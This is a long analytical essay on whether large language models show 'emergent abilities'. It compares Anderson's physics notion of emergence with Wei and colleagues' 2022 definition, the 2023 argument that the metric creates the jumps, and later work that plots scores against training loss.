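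Wei and colleagues then put the general idea into one sentence: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." This most resembles the end of Anderson's essay, where he cites Marx on quantity and quality. It leaves out his earlier argument about symmetry, new concepts and the regularities that scientists state with them.

"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" narrows emergence to abilities that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and adds that nobody could have predicted them by extending the trend from the smaller models. It also uses "phase transition" as another name for this qualitative change. That removes Steinhardt's distinction between emergence and phase transitions, and so rules out emergent change that comes gradually.

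Later accounts repeated the definition, some with the reference to physics and some without it. Stanford HAI's article credited Anderson's essay with popularising the concept of emergence, although the word does not appear in the essay. Wei and Tay summarised the paper for Google's research blog in November 2022 and defined emergent abilities without mentioning Anderson. Wei's *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists examples and names the model in which each one appeared.

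### A few particles and smaller models

Anderson wrote that we cannot understand a large collection of particles through "a simple extrapolation of the properties of a few particles". Wei and colleagues write that we cannot predict emergent abilities "simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". The wording is similar, but a smaller model is not part of a larger one in the way that a particle is part of a collection.

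Anderson's slogan was about how the parts of one system relate to the whole, but when it moved from physics to benchmarks, it came to describe a comparison between separate systems. He asks how much we can learn about a crystal from the atoms it contains. The GPT-3 models with 13 billion and 175 billion parameters are each complete systems, and the smaller is not part of the larger. The parts of a language model are its parameters and layers, and a scaling curve doesn't show how these combine to add two numbers.

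The new comparison is between systems of different sizes, which is not in itself a mistake. Anderson himself went from ammonia to sugar through a series of separate molecules, and physicists often compare small magnets with large ones. Butterfield's definition of emergence also allows for behaviour that is new compared with that of smaller systems.

In physics, though, the same rule applies to every member of such a series. One formula for tunnelling covers all the molecules, and a larger Ising magnet has more spins of the same kind that interact in the same way. The GPT-3 models share a design and a body of training text, but a parameter in the smaller model has no counterpart in the larger one. Giving the smaller model billions of untrained parameters would not turn it into the larger one or enable it to do addition. The larger model comes from a separate training run, and "more" describes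 the resources that went into that run.

The failure of prediction is also different. Anderson's constructionist knows all the fundamental laws and still can't work out what a large system will do. Under the definition of emergent abilities, prediction fails when it relies on extending a trend in test scores, which can happen even with systems we understand completely. Two- and three-metre ladders don't reach a roof four metres up, but a five-metre ladder does. Reaching the roof is absent in shorter ladders and present in longer ones, and nobody could predict this from a record of which short ladders had succeeded, but anyone who measured the ladders and the roof could. An ability can therefore meet the definition without involving a new law. To find out whether it does involve one, researchers need to know more about the models than their scores.

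### Eight tasks in five model families

Wei and colleagues mostly present other researchers' results. Their main examples are eight tasks that models perform from a few-shot or one-shot prompt. The models come from five families: GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Four tasks come from BIG-Bench, including arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The others include MMLU; TruthfulQA, whose makers picked questions that GPT-3 models tended to get wrong; and Word in Context, in which a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

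For several of these, the threshold is a wide range of scale with no models in it. For each model family, the table lists the first model to do clearly better than chance, the next smaller model, and the ratio of the larger model's training compute to the smaller's.

| Task | Family | Next smaller model | First model to succeed | Ratio of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 2 |
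| Arithmetic | LaMDA | 29 billion | 68 billion | 5 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 62 billion | 540 billion | 9 |
| MMLU and TruthfulQA | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 280 billion | 43 |
| MMLU | Chinchilla | 7.1 billion | 70 billion | 66 |

For each ability, Wei and colleagues list the compute used to train the first model that succeeded, which is an upper limit on the threshold. For three-digit addition in GPT-3, their figure of 2.3 × 10²² operations is accurate to within a factor of two. For MMLU in Chinchilla, scores could have risen above chance anywhere between about 8 × 10²¹ and 6 × 10²³ operations.

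Word in Context is the best example of a trend that misled people. With a one-shot prompt, GPT-3 and Chinchilla stayed at chance even at their largest sizes, trained with up to about 5 × 10²³ operations. Brown and colleagues suspected that GPT-3 failed because it reads text only from left to right, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads in both directions. PaLM also reads only from left to right, yet its 540-billion-parameter version, trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, did better than chance, so the flat curve had not shown that this kind of model was unable to do the task. But PaLM also differed from GPT-3 in its training data and other details, so scale may not have been the only reason for its success.

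Wei and colleagues also count some ways of using a model as emergent. In chain-of-thought prompting, the solved examples in the prompt include their intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering. This did not beat ordinary prompting on mathematical word problems until models reached about 10²³ operations. With PaLM, at over 10²⁴, it solved 57% of the problems in the GSM8K set, according to Wei and Tay. The criterion differs slightly from the one for addition. A technique counts as emergent if it makes no difference or does harm in smaller models but helps in larger ones, so the threshold is the scale at which it starts to help, and performance doesn't have to jump either with or without it.

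Some of the labels depend on the test and the models used. TruthfulQA is among the eight main examples because of Gopher, but a task of the same name appears in the appendix among the BIG-Bench tasks whose scores do not follow scale. The appendix also lists "cycled letters", in which a model has to restore a word whose letters have been rotated, as a task at which every model fails. In Brown and colleagues' tests, with 100 solved examples in the prompt, GPT-3's score on a task of that name rose fairly steadily from 5% to 38%.

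### Improvement below the threshold

Wei and colleagues asked whether models improve before they reach the threshold. They took six BIG-Bench tasks on which the LaMDA models' scores jump and plotted the cross-entropy loss on the correct answers next to the usual scores. On all six tasks the loss improved with scale even where the scores stayed close to chance, which suggests that the smaller models were learning something useful.

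In the three tasks where the model has to write the answer itself, the loss curve also bends at about the scale where the score starts to rise sharply. In the three multiple-choice tasks, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong options at first move together as models grow, which doesn't help the model choose between them. At a certain scale they begin to separate, and the score rises. A falling loss on the right answer therefore doesn't always mean the model is getting better at picking it.

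These results weaken the claim that small models show no sign of an ability, because the small models were changing measurably. Wei and colleagues could not, however, use this change to predict the scale at which a score would jump. They noted that a strict metric might hide gradual progress, an explanation that other researchers developed in 2023, but considered it incomplete because scores on multiple-choice tasks also jump.

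"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" offers few explanations of its own for the jumps. A task requiring several steps in sequence may need a model with at least about as many layers as steps, and answering factual questions may take enough parameters to store the facts. Either would explain why a task needs a model of a minimum size, much as a calculation can need a minimum amount of memory, but neither would by itself be a new regularity of the whole model.

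### Thresholds that move

A threshold found in one family of models often does not hold in another. The GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters and the LaMDA model with 29 billion used almost exactly the same training compute, 2.3 × 10²² operations. The GPT-3 model had begun to do arithmetic and the LaMDA model had not, despite having more than twice as many parameters.

The 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM does better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) and the largest LaMDA model (137 billion) stay near chance, though it used slightly less training compute than the GPT-3 model and about half as much as the LaMDA model. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM's training data may have been better, with more text in other languages and more computer code, and that splitting numbers into single digits may have helped. They couldn't tell which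 mattered, because testing each one would have meant training many more large models.

Different training can move a threshold much further. In one experiment, researchers trained LaMDA models to write out the intermediate steps of adding eight-digit numbers. This began to help at 40 million parameters, a size at which few-shot prompting gets almost no three-digit sums right. In another experiment, training on written instructions helped only models with 68 billion parameters or more, but a different group soon got similar results from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

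Newer models have also lowered the threshold for addition, measured in parameters. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) tests three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, without special training in arithmetic, and finds that they get between 98.5% and 100% of simple sums right. GPT-3's 6.7-billion-parameter model got 0.9% of three-digit sums right. But one of the three newer models, LLaMA 3 8B, did not take less compute to train. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, 50 times as many as GPT-3. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, that took about 7 × 10²³ operations, more than twice as many as the largest GPT-3 model.

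A threshold can move and still be lawful. Ice melts at 0 °C under ordinary pressure and at a lower temperature under higher pressure, and physicists can calculate how much lower:

dT/dP = T Δv / L

Here T is the melting temperature on the absolute scale, P is the pressure, Δv is the change in volume when a kilogram of ice melts, and L is the heat needed to melt it. Ice shrinks when it melts, so Δv is negative and the melting point falls as pressure rises, by about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. At 100 atmospheres above normal, ice melts at about −0.75 °C. Someone who has measured Δv and L at ordinary pressure can predict this without melting any ice under pressure. The same formula works for other substances, with their own values of Δv and L.

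A comparable law for addition would let researchers predict, from a few measured properties of the training data and the model's design, the scale at which a new family of models will start to add. The results from 2022 contain one faint hint of such a regularity. The first Gopher and Chinchilla models to do well on MMLU differ in size, but both used about 5.5 × 10²³ operations, so compute may locate that threshold better than size does. However, both are the largest models in their families, and the next smaller ones used 43 and 66 times less compute, so the true thresholds could be far apart. The arithmetic scores of GPT-3 and LaMDA also count against compute as the only variable. Wei and colleagues think it may be wise to treat emergence as a function of many correlated variables, and they state that they do not claim any ability requires a particular scale.

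## 2023: the argument that the metric makes the jump

In 2022, Wei and colleagues considered whether a strict metric might hide gradual progress, but judged this an incomplete explanation of the jumps. In April 2023, three Stanford computer scientists, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, made it the main explanation. Their paper, "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?", argues that a family of models can improve smoothly while the researcher's choice of metric makes the improvement look like a jump. It won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

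"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" takes two defining properties of emergent abilities from earlier papers: sharpness, meaning that an ability seems to go from absent to present all at once, and unpredictability, meaning that this happens at a scale nobody foresaw. The paper argues that the way answers are scored can produce both.

### From loss to accuracy

The argument starts from a simple model. Suppose that the loss per token on the correct answer falls as a power law in the number of parameters N:

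loss(N) = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the correct token, that probability is

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

which rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the metric is exact match, so every token has to be right. If each token is right or wrong independently of the others, the accuracy is

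accuracy(N) ≈ p(N)^L = exp(−L(N/c)^α)

Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration, and another smooth decline in the loss would work just as well. The table shows what happens to a five-token answer.

| Loss per token | Chance that a given token is right | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 1.5 |
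| 0.11 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

If a five-token answer counts as correct only when every token is right, accuracy rises by 14 percentage points when the chance of getting each token right goes from 0.5 to 0.7, and by 42 points when it goes from 0.7 to 0.9. The average number of wrong tokens, which is roughly what token edit distance measures, falls by one in both cases. The same outputs therefore give a steep curve for accuracy and a steady one for token edit distance.

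Weaker models may appear unable to do the task at all. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.2, it gets a five-token answer right about three times in 10,000, and is more likely than not to score zero on a test of 2,000 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues call this a problem of resolution. They add that researchers have usually tested few large models, so the steep part of the curve has few points on it.

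### What the formula leaves out

Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote that the tokens are not really independent, and in an appendix that a constant error rate per token is "empirically false". They assume independence anyway because the resulting curves look like the published jumps, and they assume a constant error rate because modelling how errors depend on one another was beyond the paper's scope.

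Part of the formula survives without them. If a model writes its answer by drawing each token at random according to its probabilities, the chance of an exact match is the probability of the first correct token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Cross-entropy loss is based on these same conditional probabilities. For a single question, then, the chance of an exact match is exactly exp(−total loss on the answer), whether or not the tokens are independent. (If the model always picks the most probable token instead, the link is looser.)

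Averaging per-token accuracy over questions of unequal difficulty can make the formula's prediction wrong. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.99 on half of the questions and 0.41 on the other half, perhaps because it can add only when there is nothing to carry. The average is 0.70, for which the formula gives an accuracy of 17% on five-token answers. The true accuracy would be 48%, nearly all of it from the easy half. For reasons like this, *From Approximation to Emergence* advises researchers to separate tasks by difficulty before claiming that an ability has emerged.

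Some tokens in a text also matter more than others. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only 9% of the tokens in natural text were "key". Perplexity on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with task performance, while perplexity on the other 91% was almost unrelated to it. If the same is true of answers, the L in the formula should be the number of key tokens, which may be well below the length of the answer.

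L counts tokens, not digits, although Schaeffer and colleagues use the addition of L-digit numbers as their example. *Tokenization counts* (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on numbers of seven to nine digits because each of them takes three tokens. The formula is best understood as a sketch of how a jump can arise, and its exact numbers shouldn't be relied on much.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

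Schaeffer and colleagues drew three predictions from their model. Switching from exact match to a metric such as token edit distance should reveal smooth improvement. With more test questions, even exact match should show that small models succeed occasionally. And as answers get longer, accuracy should fall by about the same factor for each extra token, while the edit distance should grow roughly in proportion to the length.

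They tested these predictions on the four sizes of GPT-3 that the public could query in March 2023, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, each with two solved examples in the prompt. Under exact match, the scores jumped when the answer had four or five digits. Under edit distance, the scores for the same outputs improved gradually. With more test questions, all four models did better than chance on both tasks even under exact match.

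This last result is probably the strongest evidence against the idea that smaller models lack the ability, because it keeps the original metric. The small models could sometimes do the sums, but the earlier tests had too few questions to show it.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker. A smooth curve can fit any four rising points, and the largest of these models has 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. The four don't include the 13-billion-parameter model, the smallest to score clearly above chance on three-digit addition. The edit distances show that models improve before their accuracy rises sharply, but not how steeply they improve between 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters.

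Accuracy may fall geometrically with length in the two tasks that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, but a constant error rate per digit can't account for all of GPT-3's arithmetic. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the largest GPT-3 model got 80.4% of three-digit sums right and 25.5% of four-digit sums. If each digit multiplied accuracy by the same factor, that factor would be 0.32, and the model would get only about 3% of three-digit sums right. The error rate per digit must therefore be higher on longer sums.

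### Jumps in BIG-Bench

For other model families, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results. They reasoned that if a jump came from the model, it should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas a jump made by the scoring should appear under only a few. To find possible jumps in BIG-Bench, they used an "emergence score" that the makers of the benchmark had devised:

emergence score = ± (highest score − lowest score) / typical step

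The typical step is the square root of the median squared difference between the scores of models adjacent in size. The emergence score is positive if the highest-scoring model is larger than the lowest-scoring one. Eight models that improved in equal steps would have an emergence score of 7. The GPT-3 models have an emergence score of about 7 on TriviaQA, where they improved fairly evenly, and about 320 on three-digit addition.

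The number is this high partly because the steps among the small models are tiny and the gap in size before the largest one is wide. So Schaeffer and colleagues treated the emergence score as a hint and also checked Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities.

At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps by the emergence score, and 4 did by the hand-made list. Two of them, exact match and multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92% of the jumps on that list. This fits the argument that the metric makes the jump, but a 92% share would be unremarkable if those two metrics had also produced most of the scores. Schaeffer and colleagues answer that BIG-Bench often applies several metrics to one task, and that the jumps didn't appear under the others.

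"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also suggests that some jumps may be flukes. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, a few curves will rise suddenly by chance. The paper puts the number of combinations at about a million, although its own figures multiply to 88,000.

The fairest comparison scores the same outputs with two metrics. This was possible for Google's LaMDA models because their outputs on BIG-Bench were public. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice grade jumped and calculated the Brier score instead, and the jumps disappeared. However, part of a smooth improvement in the Brier score can come from how a model divides its probability among the wrong options.

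Multiple-choice questions also need a different explanation from sums, because the model makes only one choice and doesn't have to get a string of tokens right. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the mechanism. An underlying score rises steadily, but the benchmark records a success only once the score passes a threshold, so a single question switches suddenly from wrong to right. But a benchmark averages over many questions. If 100 questions switched at evenly spaced points along the size axis, the average would rise evenly. The average jumps only if many questions switch within a narrow range of sizes, and the threshold alone does not explain why they would. This gives some support to Wei and colleagues, who had cited such classification tasks when they called the metric an incomplete explanation.

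### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues knew of no reports of sudden abilities in networks that process images. They tried to create some by changing the metric.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly with size. They then defined a metric that counted only the images whose error was below a fixed cutoff, and with some cutoffs the score stayed low and then shot up. In a second experiment, transformers classified handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily, but the score jumped if the model had to classify several in a row correctly. A third experiment found the same with handwritten digits and an older kind of image network. Those test images are separate from one another, so it is much safer to assume that errors are independent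 there than it is for the tokens of a sum.

These experiments prove that a metric can create a jump where the underlying performance is smooth, but not that the jumps in language models arose this way. The rescored GPT-3 and LaMDA outputs are better evidence for that.

Schaeffer and colleagues write that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities, only that some of those reported appear to be mirages. They could not query several of the models with reported jumps, including Gopher, Chinchilla and the first PaLM, which supply many of the main examples in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models". They also note that the best metric may depend on what people want from a model, and that human judgement might have thresholds. A sum with one wrong digit is close to correct by edit distance but useless on an invoice. According to *Understanding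 AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, metrics explain some of the reported jumps but not all, since others appear under continuous metrics.

### Longer answers shift the curve but don't sharpen it

The formula for accuracy has two further consequences, neither of which appears in the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues. The first concerns the comparison with phase transitions. Writing a for −α, so that a is positive, the formula becomes

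accuracy(N) = exp(−L(c/N)^a) = exp(−(cL^(1/a)/N)^a)

The answer length L now appears only as a multiplier of c, so making the answer longer has the same effect as multiplying all the model sizes by L^(1/a). On a logarithmic axis, this slides the whole curve to the right without changing its shape.

With a = 0.9, for example, lengthening the answer from one token to five moves the curve to sizes about six times larger. Accuracy climbs from 10% to 90% over a 31-fold increase in size, whether the answer has one token or fifty. The curve is always steepest where accuracy is about 37%, and its slope there depends only on a.

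Longer answers appear to produce sharper jumps in the paper's plots because the plots cover a fixed range of sizes, from about 10⁹ to 10¹¹ parameters. For a short answer, accuracy is already high across much of that range, while for a longer answer the range includes the curve's flat beginning and steep middle.

A phase transition, by contrast, gets sharper as the system grows. In the magnet whose spins all point the same way, adding spins narrows the range of field over which the magnetisation reverses, until with infinitely many spins it shrinks to a point. In the formula for accuracy, the nearest counterpart to the number of spins is L, the number of tokens that all have to be right. As L grows without limit, the rise in accuracy moves to ever larger models but keeps its width on the logarithmic axis, so it never becomes a vertical step.

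If the formula is right, requiring longer answers would not sharpen a steep benchmark curve into a phase transition. Researchers could check this by varying the length of the answers and testing models of closely spaced sizes. If the rise narrowed as the answers got longer, that would be evidence against the formula.

### How quickly GPT-3 improved at addition

The second consequence is a way to estimate how fast the loss on a task must have fallen for the formula to reproduce the published scores. For two models with N₁ and N₂ parameters and accuracies A₁ and A₂,

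a = ln(ln A₁ / ln A₂) / ln(N₂ / N₁)

The length L cancels out, so the calculation doesn't depend on how GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens. It assumes that the formula holds, including its assumptions that tokens are independent and questions are equally hard. The table applies the calculation to the three largest GPT-3 models' scores on three-digit addition, which Brown and colleagues reported for prompts with different numbers of solved examples.

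| Solved examples | 6.7 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion | a between the first two | a between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 1.4% | 34.2% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| One | 0.95% | 15.4% | 65.5% | 1.38 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.90% | 8.4% | 80.4% | 0.97 | 0.93 |

With 50 examples in the prompt, a single power law fits all three models well. An exponent of 0.94, calculated from the smallest and largest models, predicts a score of 8.0% for the middle one, which scored 8.4%. A power law also fits the scores with no examples, though with a much lower exponent. It does not fit the scores with one example. The exponent changes with the prompt, so it is evidently not a fixed property of the models and the task.

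Even the lowest of the six values is almost seven times the exponent of about 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found for average loss. If the loss on sums had fallen only as fast as the average loss, the score with 50 examples would have risen from 0.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to about 2.5% at 175 billion, instead of 80%. Raising the score from 10% to 90% would have required a model about 4 × 10¹⁷ times larger, compared with about 27 times larger with an exponent of 0.94.

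The two exponents don't conflict, because addition problems make up so little of the text in the average. But the difference weakens one step in the argument. Schaeffer and colleagues cite the scaling laws as a reason to believe that performance on a task improves smoothly and predictably. The laws make smooth improvement plausible, but no one could have used them to predict how steep it would be for addition.

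The small models' scores would not have helped much either. For the six smallest GPT-3 models, with 50 examples in the prompt, the best-fitting exponent is only about 0.08, so a researcher with those scores and the right formula would have predicted about 3% for the largest model. Working backwards from the large models also fails. With an exponent near 0.95, the 2.7-billion-parameter model should almost certainly have got none of the 2,000 sums right, but it got 15, so one power law cannot fit all the models.

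The small models may have been making informed guesses. A model that could estimate the rough size of a sum but guessed the last two digits would be right about once in 100 tries, or 20 times in 2,000. The 6.7-billion-parameter model was right 18 times. If the small models were guessing this way, their scores are weak evidence of how well they could add, and the probabilities they assigned to the right answers might show a steadier trend.

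Showing that improvement is smooth therefore doesn't show that it is predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, objected in Quanta Magazine (2024) that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, she said, the abilities are still unpredictable. Schaeffer was more confident about prediction. He said of artificial general intelligence in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". The published scores for GPT-3 on three-digit addition support Li's view.

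### What a smooth curve means for Anderson

Schaeffer and colleagues begin by summarising "More Is Different" as the argument that, as systems become more complex, new properties may appear that we can't predict "even from a precise quantitative understanding" of the microscopic details. This is a fair account of Anderson's case against the constructionist hypothesis, but it leaves out the other half of the essay, about the new concepts that scientists need at each level and the regularities they state with them. The summary covers only one of the four tests drawn from the essay, practical reach, which is the least reliable.

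The experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues don't quite address that test either. They concern the scores of whole models, as the definition of emergent abilities does, and none involves working out from a model's parameters whether it can add. Even if the scores of small models had perfectly predicted those of large ones, someone who knew only a large model's parameters might still be unable to work out whether it had the ability.

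Schaeffer's remark to Stanford HAI has the same gap. Larger models perform better, he said, but there is no evidence "that the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". In the article's summary, this becomes the stronger claim that language models are not greater than the sum of their parts. But the experiments compare whole models with each other, not with their parts, so neither a jump nor the lack of one is evidence either way.

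In Anderson's series from ammonia to sugar, the rate of inversion changes without any jump, yet chemists need the idea of left- and right-handed molecules only at the sugar end. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) likewise hold in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that emergence requires a new description in coarse-grained variables but does not have to be abrupt.

The shape of a performance curve doesn't show whether a new variable is needed to explain a model's answers. Take addition. One family of models might memorise the million possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 999 one by one, with larger models storing more of them. Another might learn to add column by column and carry, with larger models making fewer slips. Both families could have the same smooth curve. Whether there is a carry would be a variable that helps explain the second family's answers to sums it had never seen,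 while a list of stored sums would be enough to explain the first family's answers. A sudden jump wouldn't distinguish the two either, since a model might store many sums at once or learn to carry all at once.

The formula for accuracy connects two quantities that describe a whole model, but it isn't a candidate for a level-specific law, because it is a rule of probability and contains no information about language models. That is also why it holds across many differences in the parts. It applies equally to a typist who hits the right key 97% of the time and so types a five-letter word correctly 86% of the time. The formula replaces the question of why accuracy jumps with the question of why the chance of getting each token right improves, and Schaeffer and colleagues take that improvement as given. Wei and colleagues had raised a similar point about problems with several steps, that strict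 scoring of the final answer does not explain why the intermediate steps improve.

In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei says these abilities are notable partly because the people who train a model do not specify them, since they train it only to predict the next word. This reason doesn't depend on a jump, so changing the metric doesn't affect it.

An earlier test of GPT-3 shows smooth improvement alongside what may be a change in kind. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* reports the probability that models of each size gave to every possible answer to 6 times 4. The smallest models favoured small numbers close to the 6 and the 4 in the question. Somewhat larger ones began to favour multiples of 4 and 6, and the largest strongly favoured 24. The loss on the right answer fell smoothly as the models grew. But we need the concept of a multiple to describe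 the middle-sized models' wrong answers, and that concept doesn't help describe the smallest models' wrong answers. This was a single question, and the probabilities don't show what inside the models produced the pattern.

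## 2023 to 2025: jumps that remain when the metric is changed

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) lists four tasks on which the results of Wei and colleagues rise sharply even under metrics that give partial credit. Two of them are translating French into English and writing words in phonetic symbols.

Berti and colleagues also criticise token edit distance, under which an answer that is off by 7,000 can count as nearly right. They object to the cutoff that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo applied to BIG-Bench, where a curve counted as a possible jump only if its emergence score exceeded 100. Four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% have an emergence score of just 8.5. But the cutoff probably didn't affect the conclusion much, since Wei's hand-made list gave almost the same number of metrics with jumps.

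### Loss in place of size

The most detailed reply changes the horizontal axis as well as the metric. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and three colleagues plot scores against pre-training loss, a model's average error in predicting the general text used for its main training. Two models trained with the same compute can differ in loss, depending on how their developers divided that compute between parameters and data. Model size is also a poor guide to scores. Meta's LLaMA-13B outscored the largest GPT-3 model on MMLU with less than a tenth as many parameters and less compute.

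Du and colleagues trained three models, with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They tested each one about every 43 billion tokens, up to a total of 2.5 to 3 trillion. Their curves therefore follow individual models as they learn, unlike the GPT-3 curves.

On each of 12 tasks, the three models' scores fell on nearly the same curve when plotted against loss, but mostly on separate curves when plotted against compute. On eight of the tasks, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar set of Chinese exam questions), the GSM8K word problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, all three models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. Another 28 models, with up to 6 billion parameters and no more than 500 billion training tokens, followed the same curves but stayed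 close to chance on these four tasks.

For MMLU and C-Eval, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with the probability of the right answer or with the Brier score. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but got no better than the guessing level of 0.75. They suspect that something similar happened with the LaMDA tasks that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo rescored in 2023. Du's team estimates that only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing on those tasks, so most of the smooth improvement was among models that couldn't yet do them.

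Du and colleagues did not rescore the word problems, so exact-match scoring could explain the long flat start there. Two of the four tasks are similar exams and the other two are the same problems in different languages, which makes a shared threshold less surprising. Scores also climbed gradually once the loss was below 2.2. A metric threshold, the point at which scores leave chance level, remained after the metric was changed, but a capability jump did not.

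Du and colleagues redefine an emergent ability as one that is absent in models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. If guessing counts as zero, then

score = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

where L is the loss, η is the threshold and f rises as L falls. For a fixed amount of training text, the loss of a model with N parameters is roughly L∞ + (N₀/N)^α, where L∞ is the loss that would remain in an enormous model. The loss reaches η when

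N = N₀ / (η − L∞)^(1/α)

More training text lowers L∞, so it also lowers the size at which the ability appears. If α is one third, doubling the gap between η and L∞ makes that size eight times smaller. Size and data matter only through their effect on the loss, so loss replaces size as the controlling variable. The threshold size can then vary lawfully with the amount of training text, much as the melting point of ice varies with pressure.

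### Same loss, different scores

The loss threshold would count as a level-specific law only if it held when the parts changed. In these experiments it holds across changes in the number of parameters and the amount of text. The value 2.2 can't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the text, but a similar rule might hold with other values. Du and colleagues found that scores also followed loss in two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, but they could not test the threshold in either. The largest Pythia model never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released models from partway through training.

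*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a comparison of 31 models on 12 benchmarks that used loss per character, which makes models with different tokenizers easier to compare. This loss had a correlation of about −0.95 with benchmark scores. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) compares Llama models, which are transformers, with Mamba models, which are not. Despite their different architectures, models with similar loss on the same training text performed similarly on many tasks.

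Training loss is a less reliable guide to reasoning scores in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, varied the number of experts per layer from 8 to 256. Adding experts lowered training loss, and TriviaQA scores kept improving as the loss fell. Scores on GSM8K, one of the tasks with a threshold at 2.2, improved only up to a point and sometimes got worse as the loss kept falling. Among models with the same training loss, those that used more experts for each token did better at reasoning. Further training with rewards for good answers did not remove the difference.

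Less drastic changes can have a similar effect. *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compares two transformers trained on the same 250 billion tokens, one with 64 layers and the other with 256 layers of half the width. The 64-layer model had a clearly lower loss but did slightly worse on tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares models of the same design and size that differ only in weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero during training. Here too, the model with the lower loss sometimes did worse. Loss is a better guide to ability than size, but models built or trained differently can have the same loss and different abilities.

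In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025) continued training Llama 2 models on Basque text, either alone or with English making up 20% of the total. They found a jump in one model but not in another with similar loss.

| Parameters | Further training text | Perplexity on Basque | Score on Basque tasks | Score on inferring rules from examples |
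|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Basque and English | 3.35 | 34.1% | 43.4% |
| 7 billion | Basque only | 3.58 | 28.9% | 20.1% |
| 13 billion | Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| 13 billion | Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The smaller model with English in its training text gained 8 percentage points on Basque tasks between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while its Basque-only counterpart never made a similar jump. The 13-billion-parameter models are better evidence because their perplexities are almost equal. The Basque-only model predicts Basque text slightly better but scores 7 points lower on the tasks.

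The last column suggests why. In this test, a model is given a few solved examples, such as picking the largest of three numbers, with no written instructions. The smaller Basque-only model's ability to learn from such examples dropped almost to zero within the first few training steps and recovered only partly. Including English in the first tenth of training was enough to keep the gains on Basque tasks.

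Perplexity on Basque text evidently doesn't reflect this skill. But Du and colleagues measured loss on their models' whole training mixture, and measuring loss on both English and Basque might have revealed the damage. The gap in Basque scores also shrinks to about one point in a newer model, Llama 3.1.

### When a fact is worth storing

Berti and colleagues note that the correlation Du and colleagues found doesn't explain why an ability should appear at a particular loss. For factual knowledge, they describe a mechanism that Gu and colleagues proposed in 2025. Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into ordinary web text. Below a certain model size, or a certain share of biographies in the mixture, models learned almost none of the facts, even after seeing each one thousands of times. Models above the threshold did learn the facts. The sharp change also appeared in the loss, which is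 a continuous metric.

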